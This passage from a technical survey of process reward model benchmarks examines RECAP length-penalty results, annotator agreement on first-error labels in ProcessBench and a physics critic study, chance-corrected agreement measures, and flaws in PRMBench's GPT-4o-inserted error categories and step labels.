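| | Simple length penalty | 70.2% | 534 | 26.2% | 1,333 |
| | LEASH | 72.1% | 654 | 26.2% | 1,738 |
| | RECAP | 74.2% | 524 | 26.7% | 1,401 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 82.3% | 1,347 | 39.2% | 4,856 |
| | Simple length penalty | 80.4% | 1,681 | 41.2% | 5,828 |
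| | LEASH | 88.5% | 1,983 | 45.0% | 5,666 |
| | RECAP | 87.4% | 1,513 | 44.2% | 4,895 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave shorter and more accurate solutions after training with RECAP than with GRPO on all four benchmarks in the study. During RECAP training, the number of equations fell by about as much as the number of tokens, roughly 24%, so the model was doing less work and not just describing the same work more briefly. Three annotating models labeled 5.4–5.7% of its steps as dead ends after RECAP, compared with 19.5–25.3% after GRPO.

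To test whether it mattered which steps got the credit, Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the responsibility scores among the steps of each solution. Averaged over the four benchmarks, solutions were slightly shorter with shuffled scores, at 340 tokens instead of 352, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. Shorter solutions alone are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the redundant steps, since solutions were just as short when the credit was arbitrary. The 2.8-point difference in accuracy is better evidence that the links carry real information.

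The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B give less support for shortening solutions as much as possible. GRPO produced the shortest solutions on MATH, but its accuracy was 5.1 points below RECAP's and below the model's 84.7% before this training. LEASH used 470 more tokens per solution than RECAP and was 1.1 points more accurate, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

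## How far annotators agree on where the first error lies

Rules for errors, corrections and redundant steps only help if different annotators apply them the same way. ProcessBench requires annotators to agree on which step contains the first error, not just on whether there is one. They agreed on this less often than the finished dataset's single label per solution suggests.

### Three matching answers

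ProcessBench's doctoral-level annotators had to pass an examination before labeling solutions, but they still reported hesitating when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, and told them to still check every step of the model's solution.

Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three answers matched. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five answers matched. They also discarded solutions in which the final answer was wrong but the experts found no error (under 1%). Altogether they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

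| Subset | Erroneous: first three agreed | Erroneous: needed a fourth vote | Erroneous: needed a fifth vote | Correct: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

These shares cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Weighting them by group size gives unanimous first votes for about 54% of the erroneous solutions and 66% of all solutions kept. Since 70% of the annotated solutions were kept, those that were both kept and unanimous make up roughly 46% of everything annotated.

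Unanimity among three people is a strict test, but the same figures also put bounds on how often two of them agreed. If a fourth vote settled the label, the first three had split 2–1, so one of their three pairs agreed. If it took five votes, or five were not enough, at most one pair agreed. A randomly chosen pair of the first three annotators therefore agreed between 50% and 64% of the time.

Agreement is higher on correct solutions partly because "no error" is a single answer, while two annotators who both find an error can still choose different steps. The lower agreement on harder problems isn't fully explained by longer solutions having more steps to choose from. Erroneous solutions from Omni-MATH are slightly shorter than those from OlympiadBench (8.6 steps compared with 8.9), but the annotators agreed on them less often.

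Discarding disputed solutions also makes some of the benchmark's other results less certain. For example, 51.8% of Omni-MATH solutions with right answers had a wrong step, but that figure covers only solutions on which three annotators agreed. The true share could be higher if annotators disagreed more often about flawed solutions, as the table suggests, or lower if many of the disputed solutions contained no error.

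### Physics solutions by frontier models

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on whether a solution contained an error separately from agreement on where the error was. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps.

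The annotation instructions define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if the solution later corrects it. A plausible claim without a full justification doesn't count as an error. In an example given to annotators, step 2 puts a body at a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 makes a separate mistake. Step 2 is the first error, even though the mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

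In a pilot study, six annotators watched a training video and then labelled 18 solutions, guided by nine worked examples. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled all 237 through a structured debate, independently of the physicists.

| Question | Pairs of annotators in the pilot | Physicists and language models |
|---|---|---|
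| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4%, where both named a step |
| Same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% | – |

Random choices would have matched on the exact step 15.1% of the time in the main study, so the labels contain information about location. But in both columns, annotators agreed much less about where an error is than about whether there is one. The pilot figures come from only six questions. How to treat abandoned approaches caused the most disagreement, and this was settled only as a result of the pilot.

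The lead author combined the two sets of labels and resolved conflicts without seeing which side had proposed each label. He decided the labels of 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reach the right answer despite an error, which a check of final answers would miss. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24. In the rest, eight errors were exploratory or repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the result.

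The main experiment measured the balanced accuracy of eight critic models with and without the reference answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones accepted. It rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when the critics were given the answer and told that it was known to be correct. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). A rule that flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference, regardless of the reasoning, would score 0.888.

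Yeadon and colleagues then changed the supplied answer while keeping the solutions the same. Seven critics judged 82 solutions with wrong final answers and were told that each solution's answer was correct. Their flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. When the critics were given false answers for 50 sound solutions, the flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

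ProcessBench's annotators also had reference answers, which could increase agreement without improving the labels. Annotators who know that the result is wrong might work backwards and settle on the first step where the problem becomes obvious, which may come after the real mistake. When the critics had the true answer, the share of flawed solutions in which they named a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. The study didn't test human experts, who may be less easily swayed than these models. The references may also be wrong. The researchers judged the reference answer incorrect or not physical for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

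### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw percentages include agreement that would have occurred by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

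Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 solutions contains an error, and agree on 90. If half of their labels are "error", alpha is about 0.80. If only a tenth are, alpha falls to about 0.45, because two people who rarely find errors would agree most of the time by chance. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of defects in the work of coding agents, reports both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement between two annotators. For one type of defect, raw agreement is 0.76 but kappa is only 0.52.

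Agreement between physicists and language models was 51.4%, which falls to about 0.43 after correcting for the 15.1% expected by chance. An alpha for step numbers also depends on whether a disagreement between steps 3 and 4 counts as smaller than one between steps 3 and 9, so alphas from two studies aren't comparable either unless both make the same choice.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest published agreement, with alphas from 0.979 to 0.998. At least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, across four kinds of simple task such as putting words in alphabetical order. The annotators had no special expertise, but the researchers had chosen tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. In one example, a model sorting four words leaves out "hypochlorite" at step 4, which any careful reader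 can see. Agreement was much lower on the REVEAL benchmark, which involves claims about the world, with alphas of 0.49 and 0.46.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that three annotators fully agreed on 76.4% of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. (The figures for the nine subsets average about 81%, so either the total or some of the subset figures must be wrong.) This is well above ProcessBench's 66%, but Sun and colleagues counted agreement after annotators who disagreed had seen each other's labels and reasons, argued for their own choices and had the chance to change them, in up to two rounds. An annotator who gave in to a confident colleague would therefore count the same as one who had noticed a real mistake. The discard rate was only about 15%, but a solution stayed in the dataset if two of the three annotators agreed, whereas ProcessBench required all three to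 agree.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree on where the first error lies because they lack knowledge, because they overlook something, because the labeling rule is unclear or because the case is truly ambiguous. An agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, but other data could.

| Cause | Example | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | An annotator doesn't know whether a theorem applies. | Agreement rises with a reference solution or a more specialised annotator. |
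| Oversight | An annotator misses a changed sign. | The same annotator changes the label on a second reading without seeing anyone else's. |
| Unclear rule | One annotator marks a false claim in an abandoned attempt, and another ignores it. | Both describe the same flaw but give different labels, and agreement rises once the rule covers the case. |
| Real ambiguity | One step proposes a doubtful substitution and the next carries it out. | Informed annotators still disagree after a second reading and a clearer rule. |

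ProcessBench's annotators reported lacking knowledge when they described hesitating over hard problems. Sun and colleagues let annotators skip solutions they didn't feel qualified to judge. To reduce oversights, *AudioProcessBench* tells annotators to replay the relevant part of a recording before marking a mistake about its content. In the physics pilot, the problem was the rule for treating abandoned approaches. The rules are also at fault when they don't specify which step to label for an omitted justification.

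There is also some evidence of real ambiguity, since Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. It is unknown how common this is in ProcessBench. The pattern of votes would be a useful clue, but the benchmark discards both 2–2–1 and 2–1–1–1 splits. A 2–2–1 split suggests two competing readings that a better rule might resolve, while a 2–1–1–1 split suggests that annotators were lost or careless.

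A mechanical checker gives the same verdict every time, but this doesn't guarantee a valid label. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each step of a proof both in English and in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. Claude Opus 5 then judged a sample of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many steps had failed because of how the model wrote them in Lean, although the mathematics was sound. The researchers then removed the types of failure where this was most common.

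### Whether the labels are arbitrary

Fewer than half of the annotated solutions got unanimous first votes, but ProcessBench's first results are good evidence that its labels don't largely depend on which annotators judged them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached an average F1 of 87.9. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, this score would require it to identify the exact first error in at least 78% of the erroneous ones, averaged over the four subsets. It could hardly do so if the labels were arbitrary.

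The votes also imply that a single expert chose the final label for between 79% and 86% of retained erroneous solutions, again averaged over the subsets. So o1-mini predicted the consensus about as well as one of the annotators, even though the annotators had reference solutions and their own votes helped decide the consensus.

But these are the solutions on which three experts could agree, and requiring agreement favours errors that are easy to locate. Suppose a share q of experts would choose the most popular answer, and the rest spread their votes so widely that no other answer gets three. With up to five votes, the chance of keeping the solution depends on q as follows:

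| Share of experts who choose the most popular answer | Chance that the solution is kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |

The physics study shows how much this kind of selection can raise scores. Without a reference answer, critics located the exact first error in 26.1% of all flawed solutions. Their success rate was 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the language models and the final label all agreed on the step. With the reference answer, the figures were 37.9% and 63.2%. The subset is small, and more accurate labels may explain some of the increase, but Yeadon and colleagues also warn that selecting for agreement favors clearer errors. A ProcessBench score therefore probably overstates how well a model would locate errors in an unfiltered set of solutions.

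More recent models haven't clearly improved on o1-mini's score. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all scored between 84.5 and 84.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. Sun and colleagues measured 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5. The prompts differed from the original ones, so these results don't show that the newer models are worse. The models may be close to the highest score the labels allow, if they keep disagreeing with the same questionable labels. One could test this by checking whether the models miss the same solutions and choose the same alternative steps.

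Familiarity with a particular style of labelling may also affect scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on PRM800K's human labels, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, close to much larger commercial models. On IMO-GradingBench, where models judge whether Olympiad proofs are fully correct, it scored 57.0, while the commercial models scored at least 80.7. The same small model trained on Lean-based labels scored higher on IMO-GradingBench (66.4) but lower on ProcessBench (74.9). The two kinds of training label may treat true but poorly justified steps differently. However, PRM800K and ProcessBench both include problems from MATH, so familiarity with the problems could explain part of the difference.

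Solutions that all strong models get wrong are worth rechecking. On 200 proofs with Lean-based labels, the four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Either those proofs are unusually hard or some of the labels are wrong. Building a harder benchmark from such cases without checking them would be a mistake, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows for image recognition. Accuracy was 23% on ImageNet-V2 images selected because models failed on them, but 45% on those whose labels the researchers had verified. Nobody appears to have published a re-annotation of ProcessBench, so the share of wrong labels among its hardest solutions is unknown.

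### Tolerance, votes and soft labels

An obvious remedy for disagreement between neighbouring steps is to accept any answer within one step of the label. But this also makes lucky guesses more likely. Yeadon and colleagues compare the share of errors located, L, with the share that a critic would locate by flagging the same solutions but choosing the steps at random:

skill = (L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance)

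Without a reference answer, allowing a difference of one step raised L from 26.1% to about 37%, but also raised the chance rate from about 8% to 21%. Skill stayed almost the same, at 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 with the tolerance, so the apparent improvement was no more than would be expected from the looser rule.

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), wrong predictions were within one step of the labelled error somewhat more often than expected by chance. On solutions from PRM800K, with a median of 12 steps, about 25% of wrong predictions were that close, compared with about 17% if they were spread evenly over the other steps. On a second dataset, with a median of five steps, 45–60% were that close, compared with about 40% if spread evenly.

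A fixed tolerance would thus be most lenient for the short GSM8K solutions, where agreement is already highest. ProcessBench also numbers "no error" as −1 and the first step as 0, so a program that only checks whether two labels differ by at most one would accept "no error" for a solution whose first step is wrong.

Releasing every annotator's label, as REVEAL does, would be more useful than a tolerance. ProcessBench gives only one consensus label per item, so a 3–0 vote looks the same as a 3–2 vote. With the separate votes, including those on discarded solutions, testers could report scores at several levels of agreement and check whether the ranking of PRMs changes. Future benchmarks should also collect the same number of votes for every solution, because stopping once three annotators agree can hide disagreement. If 30% of experts would disagree with the most popular answer, the first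 three would still all choose it 34% of the time (0.7³).

The votes could also serve as soft labels, which give each possible answer a share instead of marking one as correct. PRMs suit this format because their step scores already imply a probability for each position of the first error. In the cosine example, that probability was 0.65 for step 2, and the same calculation gives 0.17 for step 3. If five annotators had split 3–2 between these steps, the soft label would be 0.6 and 0.4. The PRM would then get partial credit for the 0.17 it gave step 3, but lose some for giving step 2 more than 0.6.

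Soft labels only make sense for real ambiguity. If two of five annotators missed a sign error, a soft label would preserve their mistake with 40% of the weight. For images, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses soft labels for ambiguous cases and analyzes label errors separately. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of how annotators would split. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points.

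Another option is to ask an easier question. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates written instructions for everyday tasks. Nobody can run the steps to see which one fails first, so the score records only whether the instructions contain any failure serious enough to prevent success. The physics results suggest that people would agree more often on a question like this. Such a score may be enough for selecting among finished solutions, but it is not enough to train a model on individual steps.

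For the Hard2Verify benchmark, Pandit and colleagues relied on discussion and review instead of votes. They labelled three solutions themselves, compared their labels with the annotators' over several pilot rounds, and revised the instructions before the main annotation and review. This process can correct oversights and unclear rules, whereas a vote would only count or discard the resulting labels. However, reviewers who see earlier labels don't provide independent evidence of agreement. The process also took more than 500 hours in total.

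## PRMBench's error categories and how its errors are made

Annotators need a lot of time to find the errors that models make on their own. For PRMBench, Song and colleagues instead had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. They chose the type of error for each solution in advance, so they can report a separate score for each type, which nobody can do for ProcessBench. But the accuracy of the labels depends on how well GPT-4o inserted the errors, and the separate scores are informative only if the types are distinct.

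### The nine categories

PRMBench has three groups of categories. Simplicity covers unnecessary steps, and soundness covers false or contradictory statements. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtle traps, and also tests whether a PRM accepts different correct solutions to the same problem. Most categories are named after what a good solution has, so a "non-redundancy" item contains redundant steps.

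| Group | Category | Inserted error | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that one could remove without harm | The solution divides 1.50 by 1200, then does the same division again. |
| | Non-circular logic | A return to an earlier step | The solution assumes that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, then "verifies" it. |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts | A currency conversion adds a 10% fee that isn't in the problem. |
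| | Step consistency | A conflict between two steps | After deriving x² = x + 1, the solution substitutes x² = x − 1. |
| | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | The solution replaces x³ with the cube root of x. |
| | Confidence invariance | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty | The solution "corrects" 0.00125 × 1,000,000 from 1,250 to 12,500. |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition | The solution treats (√(x − 3))² = 5 as \|x − 3\| = 5, and so accepts x = −2 as well as x = 8. |
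| | Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks correct | The solution applies the mean value theorem to a function with three components. |
| | Multi-solution consistency | None | A second correct solution finds the price of a pencil. |

By the mean value theorem, a smooth function's average slope over an interval equals its slope at some point inside the interval. If the function has three components, each component has such a point, but the three points usually differ. The original solution gives a counterexample to the claim that one point works for all three, and the altered solution gives a false proof of that claim.

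Each of the eight categories with errors has between 750 and 758 items, and the multi-solution category has 165. The average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are labeled as errors.

### From a correct solution to a labelled error

Song and colleagues took completely correct solutions from both the training and test sets of PRM800K. They gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of the error to introduce. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or change the problem. In the missing-condition example, it changed the problem. The original equation was |x − 3| = 5, which −2 does solve.

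GPT-4o returned the altered solution, a list of the steps it had changed, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and an explanation. It therefore supplied both the errors and the step labels. Its instructions required every wrong step to be one it had changed, but included no rule for labeling steps that inherit an earlier mistake.

One worked example in the redundancy prompt given to GPT-4o, a currency problem, lists steps 4, 7 and 8 as errors, but the label on step 8 is questionable. Steps 4 and 7 repeat calculations, and the explanation mentions only those two. Step 8 consists only of "That's the final answer" and is unchanged from the correct solution. One could call it redundant too, but then the original solution was already redundant.

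For the multi-solution items, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview wrote new solutions, and the researchers removed unreasonable or incorrect ones.

Format rules removed output with the wrong structure. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications then checked 10% of the items. They assessed whether each altered solution was plausible, wrong, and a suitable example of its category, and whether it really differed from the original. They judged over 92% of the checked items correct. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items would fail the same check.

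These questions are about whole items, so the 92% doesn't measure the accuracy of the step labels. A volunteer could approve an item that contained the planned error even if GPT-4o had marked too many steps as wrong. Requiring the solution to be wrong also makes little sense for redundant steps, which don't make it wrong.

The researchers estimated human performance with another three volunteers, who labelled 450 items, 50 from each category. The volunteers' overall score on the benchmark was 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best models. Each volunteer covered three categories, so only one person judged each item and agreement between volunteers could not be measured. A low score in one category could come from the category or from the volunteer, and the 16.2 points missing from a perfect score could be human mistakes or bad labels. Multi-solution items made up 11% of the human test but less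 than 3% of the benchmark, so the human and model scores come from different mixes of items. Still, the result suggests that educated readers can reproduce many of the labels.

GPT-4o was less consistent with its own labels. When Song and colleagues tested it as a critic model, it flagged 58.2% of the steps it had labeled as errors. The two tasks differ, however, because GPT-4o had the correct solution only when it inserted the errors. Some of the steps it missed may contain errors that are hard to see without that solution, while others may not contain errors.

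PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, which also limits which PRMs the benchmark can test fairly. Pisano and Navigli exclude PRMs trained on that dataset from their PRMBench results for this reason. Such a PRM may have trained on the original solution with every step labelled as correct, which could help it notice an alteration or make it accept a familiar-looking solution.

### Overlap between the categories

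Song and colleagues define several categories as special cases of others. Errors in the empirical soundness category are "counterfactuals", statements that contradict established truth. Domain inconsistency and overconfident false statements are types of counterfactual, and circular logic is a type of redundancy. The overconfidence category differs from empirical soundness only in the tone of the false statement.

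The published examples fit more than one category. In the confidence invariance example, a step gives 0.00125 × 1,000,000 as 12,500. This is wrong arithmetic and contradicts the earlier step that gave 1,250, so it would also fit empirical soundness or step consistency. The claim isn't especially confident either, since the solution adds "I must have miscalculated earlier". The domain inconsistency example doesn't use a rule from another domain, because x³ equals the cube root of x only when x is 0, 1 or −1. The last step of that solution also changes −2x to −x, a second mistake that the explanation treats as a consequence of the first.

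The categories could still measure different abilities. For each category, the table gives the share of erroneous steps that each of four models flagged and the average position of the first error.

| Category | First error at step | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | ReasonEval-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 7.8 | 1.2% | 5.4% | 25.1% | 70.4% |
| Non-circular logic | 4.9 | 9.8% | 22.8% | 13.6% | 66.2% |
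| Empirical soundness | 8.0 | 16.2% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 55.4% |
| Step consistency | 9.1 | 13.4% | 54.5% | 29.4% | 74.3% |
| Domain consistency | 6.8 | 12.2% | 58.7% | 23.8% | 80.4% |
| Confidence invariance | 11.4 | 33.5% | 64.1% | 29.0% | 56.5% |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 6.2 | 7.1% | 24.1% | 15.4% | 34.7% |
| Deception resistance | 8.3 | 14.9% | 44.3% | 16.9% | 39.3% |

Missing conditions are clearly harder to detect than false statements, so prerequisite sensitivity probably does measure something different from the soundness categories. The differences among the soundness categories are harder to interpret. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B flagged twice as many overconfident errors as empirical ones, but this could reflect position rather than tone, because the overconfident errors come more than three steps later on average. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detect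 errors better later in a solution, while the commercial critic models do about equally well at every position. Consistent with this, GPT-4o flagged almost the same share of both kinds of error.

*EST-PRM* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that position matters. It tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions with changes that should not affect the labels, and Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to changes of position. The effect of tone could be isolated by inserting either a confident or a hesitant version of the same false step at the same point in a solution.

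The PRMBench paper gives Skywork-PRM-7B an overall score of 36.2 in the main table and 65.1 in the appendix, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the model's category scores.

The multi-solution consistency category contains no errors, so a PRM that accepts every step gets a perfect score. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 99.8 on it, though it flagged only 13.0% of erroneous steps across the benchmark. The category is a useful check for false alarms, but a high score doesn't show that a PRM understands alternative solutions.

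It also conflicts with the non-redundancy category. In the multi-solution example, the solution repeats the problem statement in step 2 and spends steps 8 to 11 checking that a pencil costs 29 cents, yet every step counts as correct. In the non-redundancy example, a step that checks a multiplication by repeating it counts as an error. Part of this difference is defensible, because substituting the price back into the original equations is a better check than repeating a calculation. But repeating the problem statement adds nothing new, and could have counted as an error in a non-redundancy item.

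### Two meanings of circular logic

An argument is usually called circular if it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Song and colleagues instead define circular logic as a chain that returns to an earlier step before going on, such as A → C → A → B. For example, a solution could rewrite x² − x − 1 = 0 as x² = x + 1, change it back, and then continue to the right answer. The argument still works if the detour is deleted. An argument that assumes its conclusion can't be fixed this way, because deleting the assumption leaves the conclusion unsupported.

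The published example fits the ordinary meaning but not the definition. The problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1. The altered solution begins with the assumption that the value is 2, rewrites it as x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 = 2, and ends with the claim that simplifying confirms it. *R-PRM* (2025), which tests its own PRM on the benchmark, also describes the category as conclusions that reappear as premises.

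Even in this example, the circularity can be repaired. The left side simplifies to x² − x + 1, which equals 2 because x² − x = 1, so the result doesn't depend on assuming it at the start. The solution is only one line short of a valid derivation, and a teacher might reasonably call it incomplete or badly presented.

A PRM could thus score low on non-circular logic because it tolerates harmless loops, misses unsupported conclusions, or both. The score doesn't distinguish between these failures, though a user would worry much more about missed unsupported conclusions.

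### The product of cosines

Song and colleagues published one full item with the scores that four models gave to each step. The problem is to compute

x = (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The first seven of the solution's 16 steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8) and note that the sines still need computing. Since sin(3π/8) = cos(π/8), the product is (½ sin π/4)², or 1/8. The solution instead tries a formula for the sum of two sines. Steps 8 to 15 are all labeled as errors.

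| Step | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Use the formula for the sum of sines. | a poor plan, because the problem needs a product |
| 9 | sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2) | true |
| 10 | Apply the formula to π/8 and 3π/8. | true |
| 11 | The sum equals 2 sin(π/4) cos(−π/8). | true |
| 12 | This equals 2 · 1 · √2/2. | false: the sum is about 1.31, not 1.41 |
| 13 | This equals √2. | follows from step 12, but false as a value for the sum |
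| 14 | This doesn't help to compute the product. | true |
| 15 | The product is unchanged, so x = 1/8. | true, but no earlier step derives 1/8 |

According to the explanation published with the item, the error runs from step 8 to step 13, which doesn't support the labels on steps 14 and 15. None of the rules for inherited mistakes compared earlier produces the published labels either. Even under a rule that every step after the first error is wrong, step 16 would be wrong, but it is labeled "correct" and states that the mistake didn't change x.

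The labels strongly affect which model seems best. Each row below shows the number of correct verdicts out of 16 when a different set of steps is labeled wrong.

| Steps counted as wrong | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0-thinking | ReasonEval-7B | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 (published labels) | 15 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 8–13 (published explanation) | 13 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 8, 12, 13 and 15 (also counts the poor plan and the unsupported answer) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
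| 12 and 13 (false statements only) | 9 | 10 | 13 | 12 |

GPT-4o rejected every step from 8 to 16. Five of those steps (9, 10, 11, 14 and 15) are true statements, but the published labels count rejecting them as correct. If GPT-4o had accepted them, its result under those labels would have fallen from 15 out of 16 to 10. ReasonEval-7B accepted the true steps 9 to 11 and narrowly rejected the miscalculation in step 12, scoring it 49.2 out of 100, while Gemini gave the miscalculation the maximum score. ReasonEval-7B gets only 9 out of 16 under the published labels, but it has the best result if only false statements count as errors.

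A good critic could reasonably reject step 8, and perhaps the steps that carry out the plan, as parts of a mistaken detour. But the identity in step 9 is a standard formula that is true regardless of the plan, and step 14 correctly recognises that the plan failed. A PRM that learned to reject steps like step 14 would penalise a model for admitting that an approach doesn't work.

We can't tell from one item how often this happens, but Song and colleagues present it as representative, and the volunteers' questions would not have revealed the problem. Independent annotators could estimate the error rate by relabelling every step in a few hundred items without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

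### Why PRMs accept redundant steps

The category results are most striking for redundancy, where RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B flagged 1.2% of the redundant steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 5.4% and GPT-4o 70.4%. These figures are hard to interpret without each model's false-alarm rate, because a model can catch many redundant steps just by flagging a lot of steps.

| Model | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps flagged in the same items |
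|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 47.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 33.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.1% | 70.6% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model used as a critic, flagged nearly as many redundant steps as GPT-4o did but couldn't distinguish them from other steps. About three quarters of the steps that GPT-4o flagged had "correct" labels. Gemini-2.0-thinking distinguished the two kinds best, with a category score of 68.5 compared with 57.0 for GPT-4o.

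PRMs may have low figures because they cannot recognise redundancy, or because nobody trained them to treat it as a fault. The training explanation fits the pattern better. PRM developers often count PRM800K's neutral steps as correct, and a repeated true statement would usually get a good rollout label. A PRM trained on such labels should give a repetition a high score, perhaps even higher than an ordinary step, since the same claim has already appeared. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B did flag redundant steps less often than the others.

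The results for ReasonEval also support the training explanation. It has a separate output for redundancy and got the highest non-redundancy score of any PRM (61.0), although Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored much higher on empirical soundness. The same pattern appears in PRMBench-STEM, an extension with 5,504 items from physics, chemistry and biology. ReasonEval-7B scored between 69.4 and 74.5 on non-redundancy, and the Qwen PRM scored between 42.8 and 44.8. On empirical soundness, the Qwen PRM scored about 18 points higher than ReasonEval-7B in every subject.

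Redundant steps are also inherently hard to detect. ReasonEval-7B missed three quarters of those in the mathematics benchmark even though it has a dedicated output for redundancy, and Gemini missed more than half. Training seems to explain why the other PRMs score near zero, but not why the best models do so poorly.

Part of the gap may come from the testing procedure. Song and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a model gives each step a validity score and a redundancy score, and a threshold converts these into verdicts. They told the critic models to rate redundancy. Most PRMs give only one score, and Song and colleagues don't specify in the paper how the benchmark uses it. Presumably it serves as both scores. If so, a PRM can pass the redundancy test only by giving true statements low correctness scores.

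GPT-4o's false alarms suggest that the benchmark used a different output for simplicity where it could. GPT-4o flagged about a third of the correct steps in each of the two simplicity categories, but only 10% to 19% in the six other categories with errors. To compare PRMs and critics on equal terms, a test would either ask critics for a single score or leave simplicity out for PRMs that have only one score.

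Song and colleagues propose reducing the share of neutral steps in PRM training data. This would remove some examples in which redundancy counts as correct, but add none in which it counts as wrong. Relabelling the neutral steps, or adding a separate output for redundancy as ReasonEval does, would address the problem more directly.

Other tests require the opposite behaviour. *EST-PRM* includes "step inflation" among the changes that should not affect labels, and it found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM most sensitive to this change. A PRM that lowers its scores when a solution gains superfluous steps would do badly on that test but well in PRMBench's non-redundancy category. Developers have to decide whether a PRM should penalise superfluous steps before either result can count for or against it.

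Labelling a redundant step as an error is easier to justify when the step is an action that takes time or money. *MedPRMBench* (2026) sorts 14 types of inserted error in medical reasoning into the same three groups as PRMBench and records their severity. Its example of redundancy is an abdominal MRI scan for a patient who clearly has typical appendicitis. The scan wastes time and money even if every statement about it is true, whereas an unnecessary sentence in a mathematical solution adds only a few tokens.

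### Socratic-PRMBench

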